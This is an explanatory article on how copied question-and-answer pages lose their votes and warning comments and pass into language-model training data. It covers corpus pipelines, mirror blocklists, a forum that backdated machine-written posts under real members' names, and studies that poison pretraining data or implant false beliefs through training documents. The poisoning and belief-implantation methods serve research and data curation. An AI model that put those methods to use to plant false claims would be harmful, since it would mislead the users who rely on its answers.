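# How copied question-and-answer pages carry unverified advice into AI training data

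## How an answer on the web becomes training text

Language models first learn from a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text mostly from web pages. Some of those pages contain answers from question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another with code. Other websites republish these answers automatically, often without the votes and comments from the original site's readers. A developer who gathers text from the web can therefore collect bad advice with no sign that anyone objected to it. Researchers know a fair amount about each stage of this process but much less about how often a bad answer gets through all of them.

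### What the original page records

The site stores more than the text of an answer. *The SOTorrent Dataset*, a research collection built on public data from Stack Exchange (the network that includes Stack Overflow), lists separate tables for posts, comments, votes and the history of each post.

The score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. According to Stack Overflow's help pages, an upvote marks a post as useful and well researched, while a downvote can mean wrong information, poor research or unclear writing. A reader who sees a score of minus three therefore knows that more people objected than approved, but not why. The score doesn't show how many people voted either, because three downvotes and no upvotes give the same result as 43 downvotes and 40 upvotes. Votes also set the order of the page. Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010) describes how this should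 work, with good content rising to the top and wrong content sinking to the bottom. Voting has not always worked that way, especially on security questions.

The person who asked the question awards the accepted mark, a coloured tick. Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* defines it as a sign that the answer worked for that person, and Microsoft gives it the same narrow meaning on Microsoft Q&A. Some askers never come back to award the mark, and others don't move it when a better answer appears years later.

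A reader who knows that an answer is dangerous can explain why in a comment of up to 600 characters, and other readers can upvote the warning. But *How do comments work?*, a guide on the network's discussion site, describes comments as disposable. Their authors and the site's moderators can delete them without notice, and they have no public revision history, so a warning can disappear from the original page before anyone crawls or copies it. Edits show whether anyone has repaired the answer, and dates help show whether it concerns a version of the software that people still use.

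Together the score, accepted mark, comments, edits and dates make up an answer's *voting context*, the evidence of how readers judged it.

### What a copy leaves out

An *answer mirror* is a site that automatically republishes another site's questions and answers, with or without translation or credit. Stack Exchange's licence allows this if the mirror gives credit. Mirror networks vary considerably in what they keep from the original pages.

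In an invented example, a programmer asks why a script stops with a certificate error when it connects to a server. A certificate is a digital document that proves the server's identity, and checking it keeps an impostor from reading or altering the traffic. Someone suggests a quick fix, one line of code that switches the check off, and the error goes away. Readers vote the answer down to minus three, and one of them comments that nobody should do this outside a test machine, because anyone on the network can now pose as the server. Twenty mirror sites then copy the question and the answer without the score or the comment.

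Visitors to the original page see a bad idea with a warning attached, but the mirrors omit the warning, so their visitors see a confident fix. Somebody who finds the answer on five sites may count five opinions, even though one person wrote it and its readers disliked it. Here, *laundering* means the loss of an answer's doubtful origin through copying, so that it looks like independent or approved text. This requires no bad intent, and a mirror's owner can launder the certificate answer without ever having read it.

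Some copies also carry a *false endorsement*, an invented sign of approval such as a fake author, a fake date or a "checked by" line. If one of the twenty mirrors put a made-up security engineer's name under the certificate answer, the page would leave out the readers' verdict and suggest the opposite one. With or without a false endorsement, the copied text loses its *provenance*, the record of where it came from, who wrote it and how it changed.

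### From crawl to training

Few developers describe in full how they turn web pages into training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, did so for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and their account gives the order of the work:

1. Crawl. Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web crawls from which developers build most open corpora, supplies the pages. The Olmo 3 team took 104 of its crawls, from mid-2013 to late 2024, and began with 252.6 billion documents.
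2. Text extraction. A program called an extractor turns the HTML code of each page into plain text and tries to leave out menus, sidebars and footers.
3. Filtering. Simple rules remove spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in the wrong language. This left 38.7 billion documents.
4. Deduplication, the removal of exact or near copies. The team found near copies with MinHash, a method that compares short fingerprints of documents, and finished with 9.7 billion.
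5. Quality scoring. A quality classifier, which is a small model that scores web pages, ranks the remaining documents so that developers can keep or repeat the best.
6. Mixing. Developers set the share of each source and topic, and they may show a high-scoring document to the model several times, which is called upweighting. Common Crawl pages make up 76 percent of the Olmo 3 mix of about 6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).
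7. Training. The model works through the mix, and with each batch of text the training program adjusts it to predict the next token a little better.

Other teams follow much the same order, with changes that matter for copied text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes the same sequence for Common Crawl data up to October 2025. *CuraWeb* (2026) applies exact deduplication right after extraction and a language check, and the deduplication cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combines corpora that others had already cleaned, so it inherits their decisions about what to remove. It does no deduplication of its own, so a page that is in both DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, two of those corpora, stays in twice.

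The certificate answer might well be filtered out, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, length rules removed 40 percent of the starting documents, symbol rules removed another 22 percent, and a later rule removed any document with fewer than five sentences. Any of these rules could remove a short question with a one-line fix. A mirror that puts several questions on one page would probably have a better chance of passing.

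None of the seven steps checks whether the advice is right. For quality scoring, Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier with chat transcripts and explanatory answers from Reddit as examples of good text, and with ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. The classifier measures resemblance to those examples, and clearly written bad advice can closely resemble the good ones.

### Where the votes drop out

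Voting context can also be lost when the original page, rather than a mirror, is added to a corpus. This can happen as early as the crawl, which records a page as it stood on one day. If the crawler visited before the downvotes and the comment were posted, its copy includes neither.

Extraction is a bigger risk. Resiliparse, the extractor behind Olmo 3, has a setting for whether comment sections count as main content, and Trafilatura, which was used to build the FineWeb corpus, has an option to extract comments along with the main text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes a third program, jusText, as focused narrowly on full English sentences, so it may well drop a terse warning. A page's comments can therefore be included in one corpus but missing from another.

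In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) replaced comments on archived web pages with test text, then extracted the pages' text with Resiliparse. About 72 percent of the inserted comments survived. The pages came from the web at large, and nobody has repeated the test on question-and-answer sites, but the result suggests that a warning in a comment on the original page has a decent chance of surviving extraction.

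The score and the accepted mark probably survive extraction less often, since neither is a sentence. A tick drawn as an icon produces text only if the page includes a text description of it. In the worked example in Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* guide, main-content extraction removes the menu links and the footer but keeps the heading and the paragraph. A score that did survive would appear as "-3" on its own line, without the voting buttons that showed what it meant.

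Filtering then removes the vote score. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes rules that discard lines containing only numerals, lines with a single word, and counters such as "3 likes". The rules were meant to remove navigation menus and social media clutter, but a vote score has the same form. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reused RefinedWeb's filters, and the Olmo 3 team, following DataComp-LM closely, removed or edited lines with too many numeric characters.

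RefinedWeb also shows how a corpus can lose the original page and keep the copies. It blocked stackoverflow.com and stackexchange.com, along with Wikipedia and other well-known sources, so that later users could add curated versions of those sites without creating duplicates. The blocklist works by domain name, so it would not include a mirror at another address. How many mirrors got in this way is unknown, but for the certificate answer, the rule would have excluded the one page with a warning and let the other twenty pass to the next filter.

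Deduplication can have a similar result. Developers usually keep only one document from each duplicate cluster, a group of documents that the software treats as copies of one another. If a cluster contains the original and its mirrors, the one they keep may be a mirror.

The order of the answers is one trace of the votes that has a good chance of surviving this process. If the whole original page is kept, the certificate answer appears near the bottom, below the ones that readers preferred. A model may not learn anything from that position, though, and a mirror that copies one answer at a time doesn't preserve the order.

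### What has to happen before a model does harm

For the certificate answer to hurt someone through a language model, four things must all happen. A crawler has to collect a copy, the copy has to survive cleaning, the model has to learn the advice from it, and the model has to repeat the advice to a user. The chance of the whole is the product of the parts, each taken on condition that the earlier ones have happened:

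P(harm) = P(crawled) × P(survives, if crawled) × P(learned, if it survives) × P(repeated, if learned)

An answer must pass every step to become training text, and some steps look hard to pass. Graf and colleagues also multiplied the chances of passing each step to estimate how often web comments reach training data. Of the pages whose inserted comments had survived extraction, only about 5.5 percent passed the later filters. With the pages' natural comments left in place, the figure was 7.2 percent.

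Copying makes an answer more likely to get through the filters. Suppose, for illustration, that each page carrying the certificate answer has a 7.2 percent chance of passing. With twenty pages and independent chances, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.928^20, or about 78 percent. But the chances are not independent, because the pages share most of their text and a rule that removes one will tend to remove the rest. The actual probability would therefore lie between 7 and 78 percent, depending on how much the copies differ in layout and surrounding text.

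A page that gets into the corpus may still leave no usable trace in the model, since it is one among billions. A model can also learn something in pretraining that it seldom repeats later, because developers then train it on examples of good conversation. Graf and colleagues saw this when they mixed slanted text about rival companies into the pretraining data of small models. After the later training, the smallest model (65 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) kept about 40 percent of the slant, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent.

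No known study follows mirrored answers through all four links of the chain, so the evidence comes from separate cases that each test a different part. Observations of mirror sites show what a crawler can collect, and the records of open corpora such as Olmo 3 show what cleaning does to copies. Training experiments with deliberately false text measure how much of it is needed for a model to learn the falsehood. The best evidence about repetition comes from people who noticed something odd in a model's output and traced it to web pages.

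## How mirrors of Stack Overflow copy, strip and rank answers

Stack Overflow has many mirrors, partly because its founders wanted people to reuse the answers and trusted Google to rank the original first. Most of what people know about these mirrors comes from annoyed users who reported them and from volunteers who list sites to block. Their reports are good evidence of how mirrors behave but weak evidence of how many pages the mirrors hold.

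### A licence that allows copying

Stack Exchange users publish their posts under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may copy, change or sell the posts if they credit the source and release any altered version under the same or a similar licence. The company chose this licence partly to limit its own power. In rchrd2's *Has anyone else noticed Stack Overflow clones in Google search results?*, a 2015 discussion on the forum Hacker News, Jason Punyon of Stack Overflow explained that if a later owner put the answers behind a paywall, somebody else could host a copy.

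Stack Overflow's *Defending Attribution Required* (2010) defines what counts as credit. Republishers must say visibly where the content comes from, link directly to the original question, show every author's name, and link each name to that author's profile. They may not mark these links "nofollow", a tag that sites use to ask search engines not to treat a link as a recommendation.

These rules don't require a mirror to show an answer's score, accepted mark, comments or edits. A mirror can follow all of them and still present the certificate answer from the earlier example as a confident-sounding fix, with the author's name but without its score of minus three.

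Many mirrors also ignored the credit rules. By August 2010, Stack Overflow was hearing about another uncredited copy every other day. The company began writing to the mirrors' owners and told users how to send copyright complaints to web hosts and to the advertising networks through which the mirrors made money. Stack Exchange now asks users to report mirrors that omit credit or claim to own the content, and to leave alone those that follow the rules.

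### When copies outranked the originals

Jeff Atwood, who founded Stack Overflow with Joel Spolsky, described the problem in *Trouble In the House of Google*, a January 2011 post on his blog, Coding Horror. Google had supplied 88.2 percent of Stack Overflow's traffic in 2010. The founders had felt safe giving the content away because they assumed the original would always rank first in search results, as it did for Wikipedia, whose legal copies searchers almost never saw.

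In 2010, users began to complain that searches led them to copies covered in advertisements. Sometimes the original question didn't appear in the results. Atwood found this odd because copies that followed the credit rules linked back to Stack Overflow, so Google could tell where the text came from. Somebody wrote a browser plug-in that redirected people from the copies to the original.

Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, looked into examples that users had collected and found problems on both sides. Later that month, Cutts announced in *Algorithm change launched* a ranking change aimed mainly at sites that copy others or have little original content. The change affected just over 2 percent of searches, but less than half a percent changed enough for a person to notice. Cutts thanked Atwood's team for its feedback and, as Search Engine Watch (2011) reported, gave stackoverflow.com as an example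 of a site that would now tend to rank above its copies. One reader replied that a search about a locked file still showed copies of Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators, in third, fourth and fifth place, below the original in the top two.

A broader change against low-quality sites followed in February and affected 11.8 percent of searches, according to *Google cuts its content farm subsidy* (Weintraub, 2011). Both percentages cover searches on every subject, so they are weak evidence of what programmers saw.

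Complaints continued for years. In 2015 a user of the network's site for TeX, a typesetting system, searched for "synctex preprocessors" and found a copy ranked above the original. By that year rchrd2 had saved the addresses of five clone sites, two of which had already disappeared. One participant in that discussion met such copies in about half of all technical searches, while another hadn't noticed any. In *Query Starter mirroring our Q/A sites*, Jokinen reported searching for one of their own answers and finding it first on a mirror. People rarely write in unless a copy outranks the original, so these reports can't establish how often that happens, but they show that the 2011 changes didn't end the problem.

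A search engine can't easily tell who published a text first. Participants in rchrd2's discussion proposed a trusted service that would timestamp each new page. Others objected that this would help only authors who used it, and that a copier could stamp everyone else's work and have better evidence of authorship than the real authors. Google could also have given Stack Overflow a fixed preference over its copies, but one participant expected other sites to call that unfair. The developer of a training corpus doesn't have to worry about fairness between websites and can put the original first if the corpus contains it.

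### Google's rules since 2024

Google already had a rule against scraped pages when Atwood complained. In March 2024 it added two more that fit many answer mirrors. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (Google, 2024) describes the first, "scaled content abuse", as producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or machines make them. The second, "expired domain abuse", is buying a lapsed web address and using its old reputation to promote pages of little value.

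By April 2025, Google's spam policies also listed automated translation among the changes that don't excuse mass scraping. Their examples of abusive scraping include republishing other sites' content without adding value. A mirror can therefore comply with the Creative Commons licence and still break Google's rules if its purpose is to manipulate rankings.

In May 2026 Google clarified that the same policies cover the AI-written answers in its search results, PPC Land reported. A search assistant can repeat a mirrored answer straight from the page, even if no model has trained on it. Schwartz (2026) reported in *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* that a spam update that began in September finished in October. In *Prediction*, Ray (2026) expected Google to go after mass-produced AI text and fake authors next. A core update, one of Google's periodic revisions of its ranking systems, followed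 in November. In *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, Taylor (2026) advised site owners on how to find which of their template-built sections had lost visibility. Answer mirrors also use templates, so they may well have lost visibility too. But these measures concern mass-produced pages in general and don't show how often a mirror still outranks Stack Overflow.

Google can lower a page in its search results or remove it from them, but the page stays on the web and Common Crawl can still collect it, so it can still end up in training data. Demotion probably forces some mirrors to close eventually by cutting their advertising income, but it doesn't change existing crawls. The crawls behind Olmo 3 go back to mid-2013, so a mirror that closed in 2015 could still have contributed pages.

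### What mirrors keep, drop and add

*uBlock-Origin-dev-filter* (quenhus, 2021), a volunteer's list of these sites, defines a copycat as a site that automatically mirrors most of Stack Overflow or GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and does no useful work on the content. Its readers can't easily vote, comment or reply. It may use search-engine tricks to attract people who would otherwise have reached the original, and overall it offers them no benefit.

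quenhus doesn't count automatic translation as a benefit, and a mirror with clear credit is still a copycat. Mirrors that exist to protect readers' privacy are exempt unless they chase search traffic aggressively. This is narrower than the term "answer mirror", which includes the privacy mirrors as well.

Mirrors that fit the definition can still look quite different from one another. Hampton, a Server Fault moderator, examined a copy that appeared to meet every credit requirement except one, because its link back to the original had the nofollow tag. Other users found copies with no credit at all. Their reports give the following picture:

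| Part of the page | Do the credit rules require it? | What people found on mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers | Not applicable | Most sites copied the wording or machine-translated it. One took questions without their answers. |
| Tags and related questions | No | A 2013 copy of a Server Fault page had both. |
| Author names | Yes | Some sites kept them, some dropped them and some invented new ones. |
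| Link to the original | Yes | Some sites kept it, at least one with a nofollow tag. Others dropped it. |
| Post dates | No | Some sites used fake dates. |
| Score and comments | No | Stack Overflow complained of copies without "context". At least one full-page copy kept both. |
| Ways to vote or reply | No | quenhus treats their absence as a mark of a copycat. |
| Copyright line | Not applicable | Jokinen found that Query Starter had added its own. |
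| Advertisements | Not applicable | Many sites added them. |

The row on scores and comments matters most for bad advice but has the weakest evidence. People who report a mirror usually complain about missing credit and seldom mention votes. Stack Overflow was the injured party when it made its remark about context, in an angry post that didn't list the missing fields.

Not every mirrored page loses its votes. One site with a web address unrelated to Stack Exchange has a full copy of a discussion about scrapers from Super User, the network's site for computer users. The copy shows a score beside each post and dated comments below, so a crawler that collected it would get most of the voting context.

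When a mirror copies a page can matter as much as which fields it copies. In April 2020 a Super User member found that a site had copied a question within a minute. That site took only questions, but one that copied answers as quickly would take them before anybody had time to vote or object. Query Starter copied after a delay, so it could in principle have included any existing votes.

A copy that nobody updates also misses later corrections and deletions. One participant in rchrd2's discussion noticed that mirrors of Microsoft's developer forums still had topics that were gone from the real forums, and was grateful because the mirrors held the only surviving help for an obscure tool. A dangerous answer deleted from Stack Overflow could remain on mirrors in the same way.

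Stack Exchange's guidance describes copiers that use fake author information and post dates to make the originals harder to find. These details act as false endorsements, because a reader sees a named author and a recent date where the original had a stranger and an old date. The licence forbids a milder form of false endorsement, in which a copier gives credit in a way that suggests the author approves of the copier.

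Building a training corpus may remove even proper credit. An extractor normally keeps a link's text and drops its URL. A line such as "View full answer on Server Fault" would still hint at the source, but an author's linked name would become plain text.

### How many mirrors there are

Enough people ran into mirrors, in more than one language, that volunteers began keeping lists of them so that browser extensions could hide them from search results. arosh (2019) started *ublacklist-stackoverflow-translation*, a list of machine-translated copies, in October 2019 and last changed it in February 2023. By 2025, 948 GitHub users had starred it, which is roughly like bookmarking a page. A Korean project, RyuaNerin's *only-stackoverflow*, had 374 stars. jhchabran (2021) started another list, *code-search-blocklist*, in December 2021, the same month that quenhus started one.

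A GitHub user called LongHairedHacker pasted three blocklists into a file of search settings that was last active in May 2024. One covers copies of GitHub pages. The second, a copy of arosh's Stack Overflow list, contains 198 domains, and the third, a list of general copy-and-paste sites, contains 35. Two domains appear in both the second and third lists, so together these lists contain 231 different domains.

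The largest group in the file is qastack. Sixteen of the 198 domains combine that name with different endings, including those of Japan, Russia, Brazil, Thailand, Ukraine, Vietnam and Bangladesh, and qa-stack.pl appears to be a related Polish site. A member of the network's bicycle site searched for the title of a question about opening a link in a bicycle chain and found it twelve times, often in translation. One of the copies was on the Korean qastack site.

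Other domain names also come in sets. Four begin with "it-swarm" and four with "web-dev-qa-db". If each set has one owner, far fewer than 198 people or companies run these sites.

Some of the domain names have nothing to do with programming. Waymanamechurch.org and faithcov.org sound like churches, safehavenpetrescue.org like an animal charity, and culinarydegree.info like a guide to cookery courses. The original owners probably let the names lapse and mirror operators bought them, a practice Google banned in 2024. But the names alone aren't proof, because hackers sometimes add pages to a site without its owner noticing, and the result would look much the same on a blocklist.

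The lists don't show how many pages each site had, how many people visited it or when it was online. Each domain is listed because a volunteer judged it a nuisance. The lists also overlap, since quenhus names arosh's list and the general copy-and-paste list among the sources for the filter. Adding up the volunteers' totals would count many sites more than once.

They probably miss a lot of mirrors too. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and checking how many turn up both times, and the same method works for lists. Only 2 of the 35 domains in the general list are also in arosh's. If both lists were random samples of the same mirrors, arosh's would have caught about 2 in 35 of all that exist, and the total would be

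198 × 35 / 2 = 3,465.

The estimate of 3,465 is fragile, because a single extra shared domain would lower it to 2,310. The lists also weren't random samples. Since arosh set out to collect machine translations and the other list had a wider aim, a small overlap is to be expected. The true number could be far below 3,465, but it is very likely more than 231.

### Counting mirror pages in a training corpus

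The number of mirror domains is a poor guide to how many of their pages reach a model, because filters may remove nearly all of a large site's pages and almost none of a small one's. A researcher could count the pages and tokens directly by matching the 231 domains on the blocklists against C4 and FineWeb, two open corpora built from Common Crawl that store the web address of every document.

The raw total would be more useful alongside the number of pages Common Crawl had collected from the same domains, which can be estimated from its public index. Dividing the total by that number gives a survival rate, an estimate of the second link in the chain from web page to harm. For comparison, about 3.8 percent of Olmo 3's starting documents remained after deduplication. If 10 percent of qastack's pages remained in Olmo 3's data, the cleaning would have kept them at a higher rate than the average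 page. A rate near zero would mean that the filters already remove nearly all of them.

A few blocklist entries are parts of larger sites, such as so.muouseo.com, and matching all of muouseo.com could count unrelated pages. Domains that changed hands are a bigger problem. A page from waymanamechurch.org could be a church notice in one crawl and a programming answer in another, so the researcher would have to record crawl dates and read a sample from each period. Finding mirrors missing from the lists would require a different search, for example for distinctive sentences from well-known Stack Overflow answers, but this would miss most translated copies.

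A count of pages would still not show how much of the copied advice was bad. For that, the researcher would have to find each original and look up its votes, which some mirrors make easier. The Korean copy of the bicycle question has the original site's name and question number, 45958, in its web address. If a corpus keeps that address, the researcher can use it to find the original question and the score of each answer that the mirror copied.

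## False authors and dates: the PhysicsForums case

Users have found mirrors of Stack Overflow with invented authors and dates, but the best-documented case is PhysicsForums, a science discussion forum that Greg Bernhardt founded in 2001. The site altered its own archive in 2023 and early 2024 by adding an estimated 115,000 answers written by language models, backdated and attributed to real members.

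### How post numbers exposed the false dates

Hall of Dreams' *PhysicsForums and the Dead Internet Theory*, a blog post from January 2025, begins with a member called ravenprp. In a reply about a graphing calculator, dated 2007, ravenprp claimed to be a language model developed by OpenAI, which didn't exist yet. In other posts, ravenprp claimed to be a structural engineer, a biologist and a hiring manager at a chemical plant.

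Ravenprp's PhysicsForums profile listed 2,891 posts. A 2019 copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, listed only 74. In those posts, ravenprp was an electrical engineering student asking for things like textbook advice. Somebody had since added the other 2,817, some of them dated before the account was created.

PhysicsForums numbers its posts in order, so a post with a higher number should have a later date. If a post is dated 2007 but has a number from 2023, somebody added it to the database in 2023. The two investigators plotted a random sample of 30,000 posts and found that numbers and dates rose together for almost all of the site's history.

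Some exceptions had innocent explanations. In 2022 PhysicsForums absorbed about 150,000 posts from another forum, MathHelpBoards, and kept their original dates. Posts could also get new numbers when moderators split discussions or restored deleted posts. After setting such cases aside, the investigators estimated that 115,000 posts remained, under the names of at least 110 members. These posts had arrived in waves between March 2023 and February 2024. They made up 1.6 percent of the site's posts but 3 percent of its words, because they were longer than average.

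The estimate is probably about right. In a sample of 30,000, 1.6 percent is about 480 posts, so if the figure rests on that sample alone, sampling error could make it too high or too low by roughly 10,000. We can tell from a post's number when it entered the database, but not who wrote it. The evidence that language models wrote these posts is their content and Bernhardt's later admission.

One of the posts, under Bernhardt's own name, contained the false claim that 0.999... does not equal 1. The two are equal, since a third is 0.333... and three thirds make 1. A reader would have taken the claim for the founder's opinion. This false endorsement was more convincing than one under an invented name, because the account belonged to a real person with a history on the site.

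### The owner's explanation

Bernhardt told the investigators that the backdated answers were an internal test of a bot. He said it was meant to answer questions that had gone more than a year without a reply, that it posted from test accounts, and that its answers weren't good enough. The investigators found it hard to imagine that 110 existing members had agreed to let the site use their accounts for 115,000 test posts over almost a year. They also noticed the site had removed the profile links from these posts and hidden the affected members from its search suggestions, presumably so that fewer people would notice the mismatched dates.

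Forum members learned of the article when pines-demon posted a link to it in *Allegations of AI misuse in PF*. Bernhardt then took sole responsibility in *Official Response to "Allegations of AI misuse in PF"* and called the decision shameful and unethical. He had wanted to counter falling activity on the site. He wrote that the accounts were real, but that he had believed, without being certain, that they belonged to decade-old spammers. This explanation doesn't fit ravenprp's 74 student posts, and it can't explain the post under Bernhardt's own name.

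Bernhardt also announced that all the AI-generated text was gone. But the Olmo 3 crawls ended well after the last wave and before that announcement, so they could include some of these posts.

They could also include a larger amount of machine-written text from the same site. PhysicsForums had added AI summaries above old discussions and lists of frequently asked questions below them. Counting these as well, Hall of Dreams estimated that people had written only 66 percent of the site's words. Logged-in members couldn't see the question lists, which is probably why the regulars took so long to notice them. A crawler normally visits without logging in, so it would have received the lists from the start.

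### Why a false date matters to corpus builders

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and machine-written text soon became common on the web. A developer who wants human writing might therefore trust anything dated before 2022. A developer who applies this rule using the date printed beside each post would accept ravenprp's reply, which is dated 2007.

Filtering by crawl date is safer than filtering by the date shown on the post, because a crawler that visited in 2019 can't have collected a post inserted in 2023. But it also discards genuine old posts that no crawler reached in time. A developer with several crawls of the same page could instead compare them and flag any supposedly old text that appears only in the later ones, much as the investigators did with ravenprp's profile.

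Mirrors would make both checks harder. If a mirror copied the calculator discussion in 2024, its copy would have the false date but no earlier crawl to compare it with, and it might also lack the post numbers that showed the date was wrong.

The posts made up only a 1.6 percent share, but they were spread unevenly. Bernhardt aimed the bot especially at questions with no replies, so its answer may have been the only one on many of those pages.

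### Signs of approval and doubt in a prompt

False names and dates can mislead a developer's filter. They could also mislead the model if it gives more weight to text that looks trustworthy. Most experiments on this put the text in the model's prompt, much as a search assistant reads a web page before replying. Prompting doesn't change the model's internal settings, so these experiments can't establish what it would learn from training on the same text.

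An early study suggested that such signs had little effect on models' answers. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave five models pairs of web paragraphs that disagreed on a contentious question, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. They recorded which paragraph each model's answer agreed with, then edited the paragraphs and repeated the test. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone made no difference or made a paragraph slightly less convincing. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made it more convincing.

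Newer experiments have found large effects when a named expert backs an answer. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models exam questions followed by one line saying who favoured which option. Without an endorsement, a DeepSeek reasoning model answered 54 percent of one set of medical questions correctly. When a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong option, its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. When a board-certified physician did, it fell by 36 points, and the model also became more confident. An invented security engineer's name on the certificate answer might well have a similar effect on a search assistant.

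Citations have a less predictable effect. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with real citations, fabricated ones or none. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 points. On false claims, which are closer to bad advice, three models made fewer errors with a fabricated citation, three made more, and one hardly changed. The prestige of the cited journal made little difference.

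Copying may matter more than any of these signs. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. A similar conflict arises when a search assistant retrieves one page of official documentation and five mirrors of the certificate answer, although the paper didn't test mirrors.

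Models also make poor use of signs of doubt. In one experiment in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models received hints on multiple-choice questions and were told how reliable the hints were. Both models moved towards the hinted answer even when told that the source was right 0 percent of the time, which is a reason to reject that answer.

A hedge isn't a dependable warning, and it can even make a falsehood harder to catch. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took climate falsehoods that three models had correctly labelled false and reworded them to sound uncertain. The models stopped calling them false in about a quarter of cases, and in about half when the wording was like "it is believed". Some of those changes were reasonable, because it can be true that people believe something false.

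Better models may not solve this. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at taking account of a source's reliability. The models could rate sources moderately well when asked, but they made little use of real differences in reliability when they updated their answers.

### Training on text that carries a warning

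Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared putting a false fact in a model's prompt with training the model on it. When an ordinary model went along with the fact in its prompt, its answer nearly always mentioned that source. After training on 10,000 documents that treated the fact as true, the model usually presented it as its own knowledge, so a user would have no hint of where the claim came from.

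The most detailed evidence on credentials and warnings in training text comes from *Believe It or Not* by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025). For each false claim, they further trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model, on 40,000 generated documents about the claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The claims included absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and plausible ones, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.

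To test whether credentials mattered, they rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or missing. This didn't change how firmly the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but that rewrite changed much more of the text.

They then put a warning at the top of every document, saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, because models easily spotted the warning and recognised the text as false when asked whether such documents were trustworthy.

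Training did work when the conversations included an instruction to *pretend* that the claim was true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer acted as if it believed the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the falsehood as part of a role, separate from its normal answers.

The wording of a warning may matter too. On the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan described a small experiment in which plain statements that a document was false did little to stop models from believing it. Belief fell significantly when a credible expert denied the claim or when the text carried the name of a known fiction writer. Models may learn more from the kinds of doubt that are common in ordinary writing. If so, a specific objection from a knowledgeable Stack Overflow user could work better than a generic label, but this was one informal experiment and it didn't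 use Stack Overflow comments.

Models can learn from falsehoods that have corrections attached. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) paired 1,611 false claims with fact-checkers' corrections and mixed them into a larger set of truthful questions and answers. After training on the mixture, four models rejected 76 percent of false claims they hadn't been trained on, up from 46 percent.

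This doesn't contradict Slocum and colleagues, because the models were trained to do different things. Raza and colleagues trained theirs to *respond* to a false claim by rejecting or correcting it, while Slocum and colleagues trained theirs to continue documents that gave a short warning and then treated the claim as true for hundreds of words. A web page with a bad answer and one critical comment looks more like those documents.

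If a claim is plausible, removing the warning probably does less harm in training than it seems to, because the model might have learned the claim even with the warning. I wouldn't rely on this much for copied answers, since 40,000 documents about one claim is far more exposure than twenty mirror pages among billions. With so few copies, the warning might matter more, or the model might learn nothing from the answer.

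The certificate answer also differs from the false claims in these experiments because the fix works, and the comment only adds that it's dangerous. Since a model predicts each token from the ones before it, a comment below the answer can't change how the model learns the answer, but the model can learn from it that this fix usually comes with a warning. If the training data includes twenty copies without the comment and one original, it contains the fix 21 times and the warning once.

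Nobody appears to have tested this on question-and-answer pages. A researcher could train two copies of the same model on the same answers, one with the comments and one without, then prompt both for help with a certificate error. They could count how often each model's output includes advice to switch off the check, and how often that advice comes with a mention of the risk.

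## Machine-translated copies and the multilingual web

Many of the Stack Overflow mirrors on volunteers' blocklists are machine translations. Translation can change an answer's meaning, and it hides the copy from deduplication. Nobody appears to have counted translated answers in a training corpus, but researchers have measured machine translation across the web.

### How much of the web is translated

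The largest measurement comes from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024). The study started with ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs that appear to be translations of each other. Its makers took sentences from 32 Common Crawl snapshots collected between December 2017 and February 2020. They used the LASER model to place sentences with similar meanings close together, whatever their language, and then paired the close neighbours.

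Thompson and colleagues joined these pairs into larger groups. If ccMatrix paired "hello" with the Spanish "hola" and also with the Portuguese "olá", all three went into one group. They worked from the highest-confidence pairs to the lowest and added each sentence only once. Removing near copies within each language left 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, in 2.2 billion groups.

Of the sentences that had a translation, 57.1 percent belonged to groups with three or more languages, and 11.7 percent to groups with eight or more. The first figure is not the share of the web that machines have translated, because it leaves out sentences without a translation. In English, 9.4 percent of sentences had one, and in French 17.5 percent, including originals and the work of human translators. Smaller languages depend more on mass translation. The average group size was 4.0 for the ten languages with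 the most text and 8.6 for the ten with the least.

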